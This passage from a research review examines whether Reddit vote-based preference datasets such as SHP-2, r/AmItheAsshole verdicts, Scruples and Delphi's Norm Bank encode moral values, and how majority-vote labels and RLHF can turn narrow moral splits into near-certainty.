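For SHP-2, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers and kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. Of the 25 Reddit features with reliable descriptions, 12 significantly predicted the votes. The table shows some of the 25, with the win rates that the reported effects imply.

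| Trait of the comment | Effect | Implied win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, direct advice | +31% | 65.5% | 19% |
| Long explanation or personal anecdote | +29% | 64.5% | 20% |
| Anecdotes or encouragement in place of guidance | +10% | 55% | 18% |
| A definitive answer | +8% | 54% | 12% |
| Informal language or slang | +7% | 53.5% | 10% |
| A joke or one-liner in place of advice | +3% | 51.5% | 11% |
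| Cautionary or corrective advice | 0% | 50% | 11% |
| A brief reply without substance | −12% | 44% | 8% |

The effect for jokes is probably not significant on its own, since 13 features have effects of at least 5 points in either direction and only 12 passed the significance test. But a separate comparison across datasets found that flippant jokes raise a comment's predicted win rate on Reddit, so the preference may be real but small.

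The feature descriptions are also inexact. Anecdotes in place of guidance have an effect of +10%, but general advice without anecdotes also has a positive effect, of +7%. Long explanations appear near the top of the full list, while detailed explanations over several sentences appear near the bottom, at −10%. A few words can't capture everything a feature responds to, and the researchers advise reading the underlying examples before drawing conclusions. They also tested each feature separately, so the effect of encouragement may include some of the effect of informal language.

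None of the 25 features describes a moral value, but Reddit voters may still consider morality, because the analysis could easily have missed a pattern found only in moral arguments. It used at most 1,000 pairs from each subreddit. If all 70 subreddits in SHP-2 reached that limit, each would supply 1.4% of the pairs, whereas r/changemyview supplies 10.8% of SHP. Even the rarest of the 25 features appears in 7% of pairs.

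The method can find moral topics when a dataset has enough of them. For example, it found features about abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict in the PRISM dataset, whose participants were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects with chatbots.

The features also leave part of the Reddit votes unexplained. They predict the votes with a score of 0.717, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a reward model trained on the full text scores 0.833. The features account for about 65% of the reward model's improvement over chance. Moral judgments could explain part of the remaining 35%, but so could accuracy, wit, or how well an answer fits the question.

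Some of that remainder may be hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* compared models trained directly on human choices with models limited to criteria that could be stated in words or checked by a program. Stated criteria captured a smaller share of what predicts community votes than of what predicts experts' selections. The study covered jokes, stories, mathematics answers and other creative work, not moral arguments, but it is a reason to doubt that a list of described traits would include everything a reward model learns from a forum.

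### Where other datasets disagree

Movva and colleagues compared datasets by taking 10,000 pairs of responses from each and having a language model judge which response in a pair showed more of a given trait. Reddit users and visitors to LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, tended to prefer several traits that the other datasets' annotators disliked. For example, Reddit and LMArena users favored responses that joked instead of giving advice, while HH-RLHF's annotators disfavored them. PRISM's participants disliked an informal tone more than any other trait in the comparison.

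Reddit voters favour definitive answers by 8 points, while PRISM's participants penalize definitive opinions by 8 points compared with uncertain or neutral ones. This difference could matter a great deal for moral questions. A model trained on Reddit might tell the son plainly what he owes his father, while a model trained on PRISM might set out both sides. But the Reddit result covers questions of every kind, including practical ones such as how long to bake a loaf, so it may not hold for moral questions. PRISM's participants also disliked it when a chatbot refused to give any opinion (−14%).

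Reddit voters also favoured comments that take a critical stance and emphasize harm, while annotators of Community Alignment, a dataset of responses written to reflect different values, did not. This is the Reddit preference closest to moral criticism. The researchers describe it as the opposite of flattery, and it could include both telling someone that they treated their sister badly and warning them that their wiring will start a fire.

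Community Alignment shows the risk of reading values into these numbers. Responses that emphasized environmental sustainability did 34 points worse there, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that people may have disliked getting an answer to a question they hadn't asked, which is a simpler explanation than hostility to the environment. For instance, someone asked for a stylish outfit for a formal event, and the losing response told them to rent or buy second-hand. If Reddit voters disliked comments about duty, a researcher would have to check whether the same explanation applied.

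These conflicts also make it harder to predict what a chatbot learns from votes. Meta, for example, had both forum votes and annotators' labels available for Llama 2's reward models. Movva and colleagues suggest that opposite preferences in such a mix may cancel each other out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

### Changing the labels

An audit can also help repair a dataset. Movva and colleagues tested this on LMArena, where refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. In the pairs where the responses differed most clearly on refusal, one chatbot had usually refused a harmful request, and the visitor had preferred the chatbot that complied.

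The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), a large improvement for so few changes. Its accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't measurably change.

Nobody has reported trying this on forum votes about moral questions, where it would be harder. The audit would first have to find a feature that separates moral positions, which it didn't do for Reddit. The developer would then have to decide which position is right. Most developers agree that a chatbot shouldn't write abusive material about a child, but they wouldn't all agree about what a son owes a father who left. Swapping labels in that thread would replace the voters' moral opinion with the developer's. Deleting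 the pair would be a smaller intervention, because the model would learn neither opinion from it.

### What popular comments have in common

*Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) looked for values in 16,000 popular Reddit comments. The sample included 100 comments from 2016 and 100 from 2022 for each of 80 subreddits, including r/changemyview, r/legaladvice and r/philosophy. Each comment's score was in the top 5% for its subreddit that year.

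The researchers gave GPT-4o each comment, the comment it replied to and a description of the subreddit, and asked for up to three keywords that might explain the upvotes. They then grouped similar keywords into 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022.

Humour and relatability appeared in almost every subreddit. GPT-4o found humour in popular comments from all 80 subreddits in 2016 and from all but r/legaladvice in 2022. It labelled 42% of the comments humorous and 48% relatable. "Ethical", liberty, traditionalism and progressivism each appeared in fewer than a quarter of the subreddits. Responsibility, respect and empathy were more widespread.

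This part of the study shows what popular comments contain, but it doesn't show what voters prefer, because GPT-4o was given no unpopular comments for comparison. If 42% of both popular and unpopular comments are funny, the votes don't favour humour. The prompt also included the fact that the comment had received many upvotes, which invites a flattering explanation.

Counting subreddits can make a value seem more important than it is. A subreddit apparently counts as having a value even if only one of its 100 comments shows it. A value found in 3% of comments would then appear in about 95% of subreddits by chance. Humour is far more common than that, but the problem affects many other values.

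Two people checked a sample of 160 comments and found that 77% of GPT-4o's labels were right. They disagreed with each other most about "relatable", one of the study's two main findings. The researchers repeated the analysis with another language model, Gemma 3, and got much the same list, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4o alone. But both models may well associate the same qualities with popular comments.

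GPT-4o classified 135 of the comments as deserving downvotes. In 93 of these cases, the reason it gave was offensive language, a personal attack or the insensitive treatment of a sensitive subject. So forums do sometimes reward comments that GPT-4o classifies as offensive or insensitive, but these make up under 1% of the sample, and 122 of the 135 come from 2016.

### Do voters reward kindness?

Goyal and colleagues compared popular and unpopular comments in another part of the study. For each subreddit and year, they sampled up to 2,500 comments from the top 5% by score and an equal number from the bottom 70%. Three existing models rated each comment for supportiveness, agreement and politeness, and the researchers combined the ratings into one measure of prosocial language.

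More prosocial comments were less likely to be popular in 76.3% of the subreddits with a statistically significant result in 2016 and 82% of those in 2022. The paper's counts imply that about 59 of the 80 subreddits had significant results in 2016 and about 50 in 2022. Prosocial language was therefore associated with lower scores in about 45 of all 80 subreddits in 2016 and 41 in 2022, or slightly more than half.

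There were exceptions. In r/aww, where people post pictures of cute animals, and in r/science, prosocial language went with much higher scores in 2016.

The measure treats agreement as prosocial, so a considerate comment that tells someone they are wrong gets a lower rating than one that simply agrees. This makes little sense as a measure of moral character on r/changemyview, where the purpose is to disagree with the poster. The results therefore don't show that most of these forums reward unkindness.

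The researchers also compared comments from different threads. A short "thanks, that helped" deep in a conversation is polite and supportive, but few people will see it or vote on it. Some of the relationship between politeness and votes may therefore come from where polite comments appear. SHP's pairs, which use only direct replies to the same post, would be a fairer comparison.

GPT-4o found prosociality in popular comments from 56 subreddits in 2016 and 49 in 2022, but the study's comparison of popular and unpopular comments suggests that voters often don't reward it. Part of the conflict comes from the measures, since fewer than half of the comments that GPT-4o labelled prosocial got a high rating from the older models. But the conflict also shows that a list of values taken only from popular comments can be misleading about what voters reward.

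### Does moral approval go with a higher score?

Botzer and colleagues looked at moral judgments more directly and found that posts score higher when the top-voted comment defends the poster. This finding depends on how well their classifier works outside AITA. They trained it on about 1.26 million AITA comments that stated a verdict, but commenters in the ten other subreddits don't use those labels, and the researchers couldn't verify its accuracy there. The classifier also labels every comment positive or negative, even if the comment judges nobody. On r/CasualConversation, many posts it counted as morally approved had no moral content. On r/changemyview, people who refused to change their minds often received comments that it classified as negative. Those comments may express frustration with someone who won't engage, which isn't quite the same as moral disapproval.

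The study also found that the top-voted comment went against men more often than women. On r/relationship_advice, which Anthropic included in its Reddit training data, it did so for 33% of posters who identified themselves as men and 27% of those who identified themselves as women. On r/relationships, the figures were 35% and 27%. The association is weak, and men and women may have described different kinds of behaviour, so these figures don't prove that voters hold men to a stricter standard. A researcher could test for that by changing only the poster's gender in a story and checking whether people's judgments change.

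For someone training a reward model, the study's main limitation is that it covers post scores. A preference pair contains two comments under the same post, and Botzer and colleagues didn't compare the winning comment with the losing ones. If every commenter on a thread defends the poster, voters can't express a preference for that position by voting on the comments.

### Do values help predict votes?

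*PrefPalette* comes closest to an audit of values in preference pairs made from votes. It tests whether information about values helps a model predict which of two Reddit comments scored higher. It covers ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, tradition, power and hedonism, and nine aspects of style, such as politeness, humour and directness.

A large language model rewrote comments to show more or less of one trait while keeping the rest of the meaning. Smaller models learned to recognize each trait from these rewrites, and the preference model then learned how much weight to give each trait. The table shows the preference model's accuracy with and without the two groups of traits.

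| Subreddit | Neither | Values only | Style only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/Conservative | 74.5% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| r/humor | 87.3% | 88.6% | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| r/unpopularopinion | 69.0% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Average of 45 subreddits | 83.7% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 84.9% |

On average, values improved accuracy about as much as style did, but adding them to a model that already included style improved accuracy by only 0.4 points. On r/Conservative and r/unpopularopinion, where one might expect values to matter most, adding values made no difference. Moral values may have little effect on votes, or a model may already pick them up from the text, in which case naming them adds nothing.

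The learned weights show how important a trait is, but not whether voters like it. A large weight on tradition could come from a forum where voters reward traditional views or one where they punish them. The researchers also didn't have people check the trait ratings directly. Several of Schwartz's values, such as hedonism and stimulation, aren't moral values in the ordinary sense.

### Style or moral values?

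Most of the reliable findings concern style, and the ones closer to morality have weaker evidence behind them.

| Finding | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Reddit voters favour direct, definitive and informal comments (Movva and colleagues) | Style |
| Reddit voters favour comments that emphasize harm (Movva and colleagues) | Possibly moral criticism, possibly practical warnings |
| Popular comments are often funny or relatable (Goyal and colleagues) | Style, with no comparison to unpopular comments |
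| Prosocial language goes with lower scores in about half of subreddits (Goyal and colleagues) | Tone, including whether a comment agrees |
| Posts score higher when the top comment defends the poster (Botzer and colleagues) | Moral judgment, but of posts |
| Values slightly improve predictions of votes (*PrefPalette*) | Values, but not which ones voters approve of |

No published audit seems to isolate the moral content of preference pairs from r/changemyview or a similar forum. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Kim et al., 2024) examines SHP-2's pairs from a single forum, r/askacademia. Its 13 factors cover matters such as length, fluency and whether the answer addresses the question, but none of them is moral.

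The data for such an audit already exists. If only a tenth of SHP's 41,646 pairs from r/changemyview contrast opposing moral positions, about 4,200 would be useful. A position that won 53% of them would be almost four standard errors above an even split, so even a slight moral preference should be detectable. Precision would be lower in practice because the same popular comment can appear in many pairs.

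*The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) already provides some of the labelling, with Reddit comments labelled for moral concerns such as care, equality and loyalty. These labels identify the concern a comment raises but not necessarily its conclusion. One comment may say that loyalty obliges a son to help his father, and another that the father forfeited his son's loyalty when he left. An audit would need to record which side each comment takes and compare comments of similar length, tone and practical usefulness. Otherwise, voters' preference for practical advice about paying the rent could be mistaken for a judgment about what the son owes.

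## What do verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole teach?

Commenters on AITA usually give a verdict stating which side they take. This makes the forum the most direct source of moral judgments on Reddit, and researchers have used it to build datasets and test models. The verdicts show some clear patterns, such as leniency toward people who refuse what a relative wants from them. But what a model learns also depends on how researchers turn a thread into a label and what the poster chose to tell.

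### How the forum reaches a verdict

A poster describes a conflict under a title that begins with "AITA", or with "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole") if they haven't acted yet. Commenters reply with one of five tags. YTA means the poster is in the wrong, NTA means the other party is, ESH means everyone is, and NAH means no one is. INFO is a request for more information.

According to *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022), a bot waits 18 hours, a period the community chose, and then attaches the verdict of the highest-scoring comment to the post. Voting continues afterwards and scores can change drastically, so someone who downloads the thread later can't be sure which comment supplied the verdict.

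The official verdict therefore comes from a single comment, which may have received the most votes because of its jokes, advice or early posting as well as its conclusion.

The audience is large. Nautilus puts the forum's membership at 24 million, and Chen and colleagues report 2.8 million weekly visitors in 2026.

### One thread, three labels

Suppose the son in the earlier example asks on AITA whether he is wrong to refuse to help his sick father with the rent, and nine people give a verdict.

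| Verdict | Comments | Their scores | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA (the son is wrong) | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| NTA (the father is wrong) | 3 | 300, 150, 50 | 500 |
| NAH (no one is wrong) | 5 | 40, 30, 20, 10, 5 | 105 |

The bot would label the post YTA because the top comment blames the son. A researcher who counts comments would label it NAH, and one who weights each comment by its score would label it NTA. Depending on the method, a model trained on the thread could learn that the son is wrong, that neither of them is, or that his father is.

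Researchers often merge the verdicts YTA with ESH and NTA with NAH, which leaves only the question of whether the poster is at fault. Merging doesn't remove the problem here, because the official verdict blames the son even though only 11% of the comments, with 40% of the total score, blame him.

Real threads probably rarely diverge this much. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) calculated the share of verdicts against the poster in 369,161 threads, with and without weighting comments by upvotes. The two versions correlated at 0.96. They preferred the weighted version because most users express a view by upvoting someone else's comment, but their results were substantively the same either way. Even with a correlation this high, the two versions can still give opposite verdicts in close cases, and the study didn't compare either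 one with the top comment alone.

The top comment's verdict is also hard to predict from the story. In *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2022), a language model predicted a post's verdict with 62% accuracy and a comment's verdict with 86% accuracy. Most of the gap is probably because comments, unlike posts, include arguments for a verdict. Some of it may come from luck in which comment reached the top.

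### What Scruples records

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021), the best-known AITA dataset, avoids the top-comment problem because it doesn't use upvotes. It contains 32,766 stories posted between November 2018 and April 2019 and 626,714 judgments of them, each a verdict that someone wrote in a direct reply to the post. A comment counts as one judgment whether its score is 1 or 2,000.

Scruples contains the opinions of people who commented and leaves out everyone who only voted, so it is not a vote-based dataset in the sense used here. These are the shares of each verdict in its development set.

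| Verdict | Share of judgments |
|---|---|
| The other party is wrong | 54.4% |
| The poster is wrong | 29.8% |
| No one is wrong | 8.9% |
| Everyone is wrong | 4.8% |
| More information needed | 2.1% |

The judgments clear the poster 63.3% of the time. A model could agree with most commenters just by telling everyone they did nothing wrong, so a developer who trains on this data should check that the model hasn't learned only to do that.

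Many individual labels rest on few opinions. The average story has 19 judgments, but the median is eight, because some stories attracted thousands. Suppose 60% of potential commenters would side with a poster, and eight of them comment at random. A majority would blame the poster 17% of the time, and the eight would split evenly another 23% of the time. Real commenters also see earlier comments, so their judgments are less independent than this calculation assumes.

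Unlike SHP, Scruples includes edited posts, but it uses their original text, which a forum bot saves in the comments. A model therefore can't learn the verdict from an edit in which the poster responds to commenters.

Scruples also includes 10,000 pairs of short actions taken from the post titles. Five paid crowdworkers judged which action in each pair was less ethical. In one example, all five thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

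The language models that Lourie and colleagues tested came much closer to human performance on the short pairs than on the full stories. On the pairs, the best model scored 0.783 out of 1 and people scored 0.804. On the stories, the best model scored 0.305 and people scored 0.490. The measure, macro F1, gives every possible answer equal weight, however rare it is. Scores on the two tasks aren't directly comparable because the stories have five possible answers and the pairs only two.

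Lourie and colleagues conclude that the models had more trouble understanding complicated stories than learning basic ethical judgments. This is plausible for models of that period. Chatbots now understand such stories much better, and researchers test them on AITA too. For example, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from early 2025.

### AITA posts in the ETHICS benchmark

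ETHICS, the benchmark on which Anthropic tested its vote-trained reward models, uses AITA posts as longer scenarios in its task on whether an action is morally acceptable. The benchmark includes only posts on which the forum largely agreed, so that each scenario would have a clear answer.

Suppose such a filter requires 95% agreement. A thread would pass if 190 of 200 people cleared the poster, but not if only 140 did. The filter would remove the son's thread and most others on which thoughtful people might differ. Removing them is reasonable for a test that needs an answer key, but a high score then shows only that a model can recognize what nearly everyone on the forum believes. It is little evidence of how the model would judge a contested case. People outside AITA may also disagree with the forum's consensus.

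The filter probably also favours threads where the dissenters sounded hesitant. In the 135 AITA dilemmas that Chen and colleagues studied, when fewer than about 30% of commenters disagreed with the majority, the majority usually expressed more certainty than the minority.

### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2021) describes Delphi, an attempt to teach a model everyday morality. Given a short description of an action, Delphi returns a judgment such as "it's rude" or "it's okay".

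Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the research, lists four sources for the data.

| Source | Judgments | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short narratives |
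| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Statements about social groups |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Unambiguous moral situations |

Nguyen and colleagues note that Delphi's training data includes parts of AITA. But the judgments in the Norm Bank came from crowdworkers, most of them educated white Americans, and not from Reddit's voters. Delphi therefore mainly learned what those workers thought about a situation, even when the situation came from a forum.

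Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) report in *The Moral Integrity Corpus* that the 2021 version of Delphi was also trained on Scruples, which the later list leaves out. They don't say which part of Scruples Delphi used. If it used the pairs of actions, those labels came from crowdworkers too.

The researchers started with UNICORN, an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions, and trained it further on the Norm Bank. The resulting model, Delphi, could respond to small changes in a situation. According to the 2021 paper, it classified ignoring a phone call from your parents as rude, but as okay if they had abandoned you.

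Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of situations it hadn't seen. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, matched 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with some examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 matched 79.5% without examples. The comparison favours Delphi, because it had trained on judgments from the same collection and could learn the workers' labelling habits as well as their morals. With only 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, Delphi still reached 86.9%. Most of the test therefore seems to involve judgments that a capable model can learn from a small sample, and it doesn't show how Delphi would do on a long AITA story.

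Delphi's failures became obvious when the public tried it. According to Carnegie Council, visitors to Delphi's website easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Delphi also labeled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept conditions before asking anything.

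The 2025 version measures some of these problems by combining 38 statements about human rights with 213 descriptions of people and checking whether Delphi agreed that each group had each right. Delphi failed in 1.3% of cases overall, but in 6.07% of those about socioeconomic groups, such as poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have a right, the overall failure rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi may therefore have made some of the errors because it treated the original statements as descriptions of the world, where homeless people often can't exercise their rights. Extra training on difficult questions from the public reduced the two overall rates from 1.3% to 0.7% and from 0.2% to 0.1%.

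Delphi also had too little information about other cultures. It labeled eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticizes Delphi's training data for mixing moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi generated the judgments that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad" and that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee, but the first is medical advice and the second a religious rule. In the journal version of the Delphi paper, Jiang and colleagues defend a broad approach, citing research in moral psychology that finds no coherent boundary between moral norms and social conventions. That is a fair defence of including manners, but not of including medical advice. AITA has a similar problem, since its commenters use the same five verdicts for a betrayal and for a breach of wedding etiquette.

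### What draws blame on AITA

The study by Yudkin and colleagues is more useful than Delphi as evidence about the forum's own values. They identified 29 types of conflict, had people label 5,090 posts, and trained a language model to label the rest. A post can belong to several types. They then calculated the upvote-weighted share of verdicts that blamed the poster, using only posts in which the poster had done the thing in question.

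| Type of conflict | Share of posts | Average blame |
|---|---|---|
| Passing judgment on someone | 8.7% | 42.7% |
| Overreacting to someone's behaviour | 35.7% | 38.0% |
| Harming or offending someone by accident | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| Doing something that someone close disapproves of | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| Having a feeling that may be inappropriate | 12.7% | 28.1% |
| Not doing what someone close wants or expects | 24.0% | 23.6% |

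The average blame rate across all posts was 31%. Dishonesty drew the most blame, with 45.3% for cheating in a situation that depends on trust and 43.2% for deliberately misleading someone. Intentional harm drew somewhat less, at 39.2%. Concealing something, at 35.1%, drew less blame than lying about it.

The verdicts don't show that AITA users consider lying worse than hurting people, because people ask the forum about cases in which they are unsure, and someone who has done serious harm has less reason to ask. Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't compare lies and harms of equal severity. The differences are also modest. Even for cheating, more than half of the weighted verdicts cleared the poster.

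The high figure for passing judgment is more surprising, since the forum's commenters are there to judge people themselves. Yudkin and colleagues suggest that moralizing may make a person seem self-righteous or hypocritical. A model trained on these verdicts might learn to avoid criticizing people.

People surveyed outside Reddit tended to condemn the same kinds of behaviour as the forum's users. In the survey, 510 people chosen to match the US census described times when they had worried about being in the wrong, and other participants rated how wrong each person had been. Across the 29 types, these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with blame on AITA.

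Agreement on individual posts was weaker. The people who labelled the 5,090 posts also gave their own verdicts, which had a correlation of 0.59 with the forum's. Only three or four people judged each post, and verdicts from such small groups are noisy, so the true agreement is probably higher. Even so, the forum and another group of Americans could still reach different verdicts on many posts.

### Duties to family and personal choice

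In the study, people who didn't do what someone close to them wanted received the least blame on average. If the son's case matched that average, about three quarters of the weighted verdicts would be in his favor. Nguyen and colleagues also found that most posts about family received a verdict of NTA ("not the asshole").

Yudkin and colleagues connect this with what therapists call setting boundaries, and conclude that people may worry too much about refusing requests. A model trained on the verdicts could easily learn the same lesson, that people don't owe their relatives much.

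The verdicts are weak evidence that commenters reject duties to family. People generally judge failing to act less harshly than acting, whether or not a relative is involved. The category also covers refusals of any request from someone close, however unreasonable, so a woman whose sister demands that she pay for a wedding is grouped with a man who won't visit his dying mother. If most of the posts describe demands like the sister's, commenters could clear nearly everyone and still believe in strong duties to family. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to vary how reasonable the request is while keeping the relationship the same.

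A verdict of NTA means only that the son isn't to blame for refusing. Helping his father might still be the better thing to do, but none of the five verdicts can express that. A model trained on the verdict alone could treat "you may refuse" as "you should refuse", whereas the comments often contain advice that distinguishes the two.

The leniency may not hold in other cultures either. Yudkin and colleagues note that Western moral judgments often put individual rights first, while more collectivist societies may put more weight on harmony in relationships and on what children owe their parents. In such a society, English-language verdicts from AITA would be a poor guide to what the son's neighbours think.

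Nguyen and colleagues tried to identify values directly from people's words by searching posts and winning comments for terms linked to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five concerns of moral foundations theory. Posters who wrote about both family and religion often appealed to loyalty and sanctity, while the winning comments focused on sanctity. So commenters don't simply adopt the poster's framing of the problem.

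However, 43% of the winning comments contained no moral term from the word list. One of these told an employer that he should have given a man whose parents had died a chance to improve before firing him, which is an argument about fairness. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) repeats part of this analysis and warns researchers about the limits of counting words.

### The poster's age and gender

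Earlier research on AITA reportedly found that commenters judge men and older posters more harshly. This fits the gender difference Botzer and colleagues found on two relationship forums.

Differences in behaviour could again explain the result. Older posters, for example, are more likely to write about their children or employees, over whom they have some power. But a model would learn from the association whatever its cause. If fathers are judged to be in the wrong more often than sons, the model may become more likely to judge against someone because he is a father.

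### From verdicts to values

Commenters hear only the poster's side. A son can write that his father drank and leave out that he once borrowed money from his father and never paid it back. Even if 90% of commenters side with the son, they might have judged him differently had they known about the loan.

There is some evidence that a poster's wording affects the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that posters who used the passive voice about themselves were more likely to get a favourable verdict. A phrase like "I was shouted at" makes the writer sound like a victim, but real victims would also write this way, so the correlation doesn't prove that the wording influenced the verdicts.

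Commenters seem untroubled by hearing only one side of a conflict. Just 2.1% of the judgments in Scruples are tagged as requests for more information. Some commenters may ask questions without using the tag, but a model trained on the labels would still get almost no examples of withholding judgment. Learning to judge this readily would be bad for the model, because it will usually get only one side's account too.

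Moderators also prohibit posts about reproductive autonomy, revenge, violence and conflicts with large social groups, so a model trained on AITA gets no direct evidence of how the forum's members would judge an abortion or an act of revenge. It would have to extrapolate from disputes over topics such as weddings and rent. Datasets miss posts that people deleted before researchers collected them, too. If posters are more likely to delete a story after the forum condemns it, the remaining threads will make the forum look more lenient than it is.

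Some of the stories are surely invented, though none of the studies discussed here estimates how many. Commenters who believe a false story can still give a sincere judgment of the behaviour it describes. The harm is more likely to come from the kinds of stories people invent. Someone writing to attract attention has a reason to include an obvious villain, and too many such stories would teach a model that most conflicts have one.

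Even the overall balance of verdicts can shift. Nguyen and colleagues found that the share of posts officially judged NTA fell from 65.3% in 2018 to 55.1% in 2019. That is a large change for a single year, although they describe the shares as consistent. The forum was growing quickly, so the posters, the commenters or the kinds of conflict may have changed. A model trained on the 2018 threads would learn to side with posters more often than one trained on those from 2019, even if individual members' moral views stayed the same.

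## What happens to moral disagreement when votes are used for training?

When a developer labels answers by their vote totals, a narrow majority can look like near certainty. If 55% of voters favour one answer and 45% favour another, the label records only that the first answer won, and with enough voters it wins almost every time. Some training methods can preserve the split, but most need information that Reddit scores leave out.

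### How 55% becomes 99.9%

Suppose 55% of a forum's members favour answer X to a moral question and 45% favour answer Y. If a developer asked each member to choose between them, 55% of the labels would be for X. A reward model that fits those labels gives X a reward ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20 higher than Y's, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap into a 55% chance that a member prefers X.

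Now suppose 100 members vote, each upvoting only the answer they favour, and the developer labels the answer with more votes as preferred. X wins about 82% of the time. The table shows how the result changes with the number of voters. Ties produce no label, so the last two columns leave them out.

| Voters per thread | X ahead | Tie | Y ahead | X's share of labels | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
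| 1 | 55.0% | none | 45.0% | 55.0% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 50.4% | 23.4% | 26.2% | 65.9% | 0.66 |
| 100 | 81.7% | 4.8% | 13.5% | 85.8% | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.9% | 7.3 |

One thread gives only one label for X and Y, so the effect appears when a model learns from many threads that raise similar questions. If 45% of voters favour Y and each thread has 1,000 voters, Y loses nearly every time, and the labels don't record how much support it had.

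Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) show in *How many labelers do you have?* that a model trained on majority labels learns the chance that a majority will choose an answer, not the chance that one person will. In their mathematical model, the resulting overconfidence about individual choices grows roughly with the square root of the number of labelers, so quadrupling the number of voters roughly doubles it.

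Their analysis also gives a reason to use majority labels, which hold up better than individual labels if the developer's assumptions about the labelers are wrong. If those assumptions are right, training on every individual label works better. Vote totals may therefore be a good way to learn which answer is more popular, but not how popular it is. However, the analysis treats disagreement as noise around a standard that all the labelers share, and on a moral question the 45% may hold a different view.

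### What real threads change

The example assumes that people vote independently, that support for X is the same in every thread, and that nobody downvotes. None of this is quite true on Reddit.

Herding makes votes less independent. Suppose the first ten voters decide for themselves and everyone after them upvotes whichever answer is ahead. X then wins 66% of the threads that aren't tied after ten votes, however many people vote. The final scores would still be lopsided, perhaps 996 votes to 4. So herding can make the majority's answer win less often while making each result look more decisive than it was.

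Variation in support between threads also limits the effect. If support for X averages 55% and is normally distributed across threads with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, X wins about 69% of very large threads. It would win almost all of them if its support were 55% in every thread.

Downvotes can remove the disagreement from the data. If all 100 members also downvoted the answer they opposed, Y would score −9, and SHP would exclude the pair.

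Stanford suggests keeping only pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, which would discard about 99% of the 100-voter threads in the example. This would mostly prevent the false certainty, but X would win nearly all the remaining threads.

### Training can sharpen the split again

Even if the reward is accurate, the finished chatbot may not reflect the split among voters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes "preference collapse", in which later training amplifies biases already present in the reward.

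If RLHF reaches its theoretical optimum, the odds of giving answer X instead of Y become

$$\frac{P(X)}{P(Y)} = \frac{P_0(X)}{P_0(Y)} \times e^{(r_X - r_Y)/\beta}$$

where $P_0$ is the starting model's probability and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting. The accurate gap of 0.20 then makes the model choose X over Y 88% of the time. With the gap of 1.80 from 100-voter labels, it would almost never give Y. Only a penalty ten times as strong, with $\beta$ at 1, would turn the accurate gap into a 55–45 mixture of answers.

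Perhaps nobody wants a model that gives X 55% of the time. An answer that explains the disagreement could be more useful to the son than a random choice between telling him to pay and telling him to refuse. But a developer can't train a model to give that kind of answer on divided questions without knowing which ones they are.

### Do reward models recognize divided cases?

Keeping every person's label doesn't automatically solve the problem. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several paid annotators compared the same responses. Annotators disagreed meaningfully on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

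The researchers trained some reward models on the majority's label and others on every annotator's label. On MultiPref pairs where annotators largely agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave the chosen response a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels.

The models had become more cautious in general, but neither model's reward gaps distinguished divided pairs from agreed ones. Using a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

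This evidence is about reward models, not forum votes or ethics. Each pair had only three to five annotators, and more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. A model might recognize moral disagreement more easily from the text, since some topics are known to be divisive.

### When voters rank three answers differently

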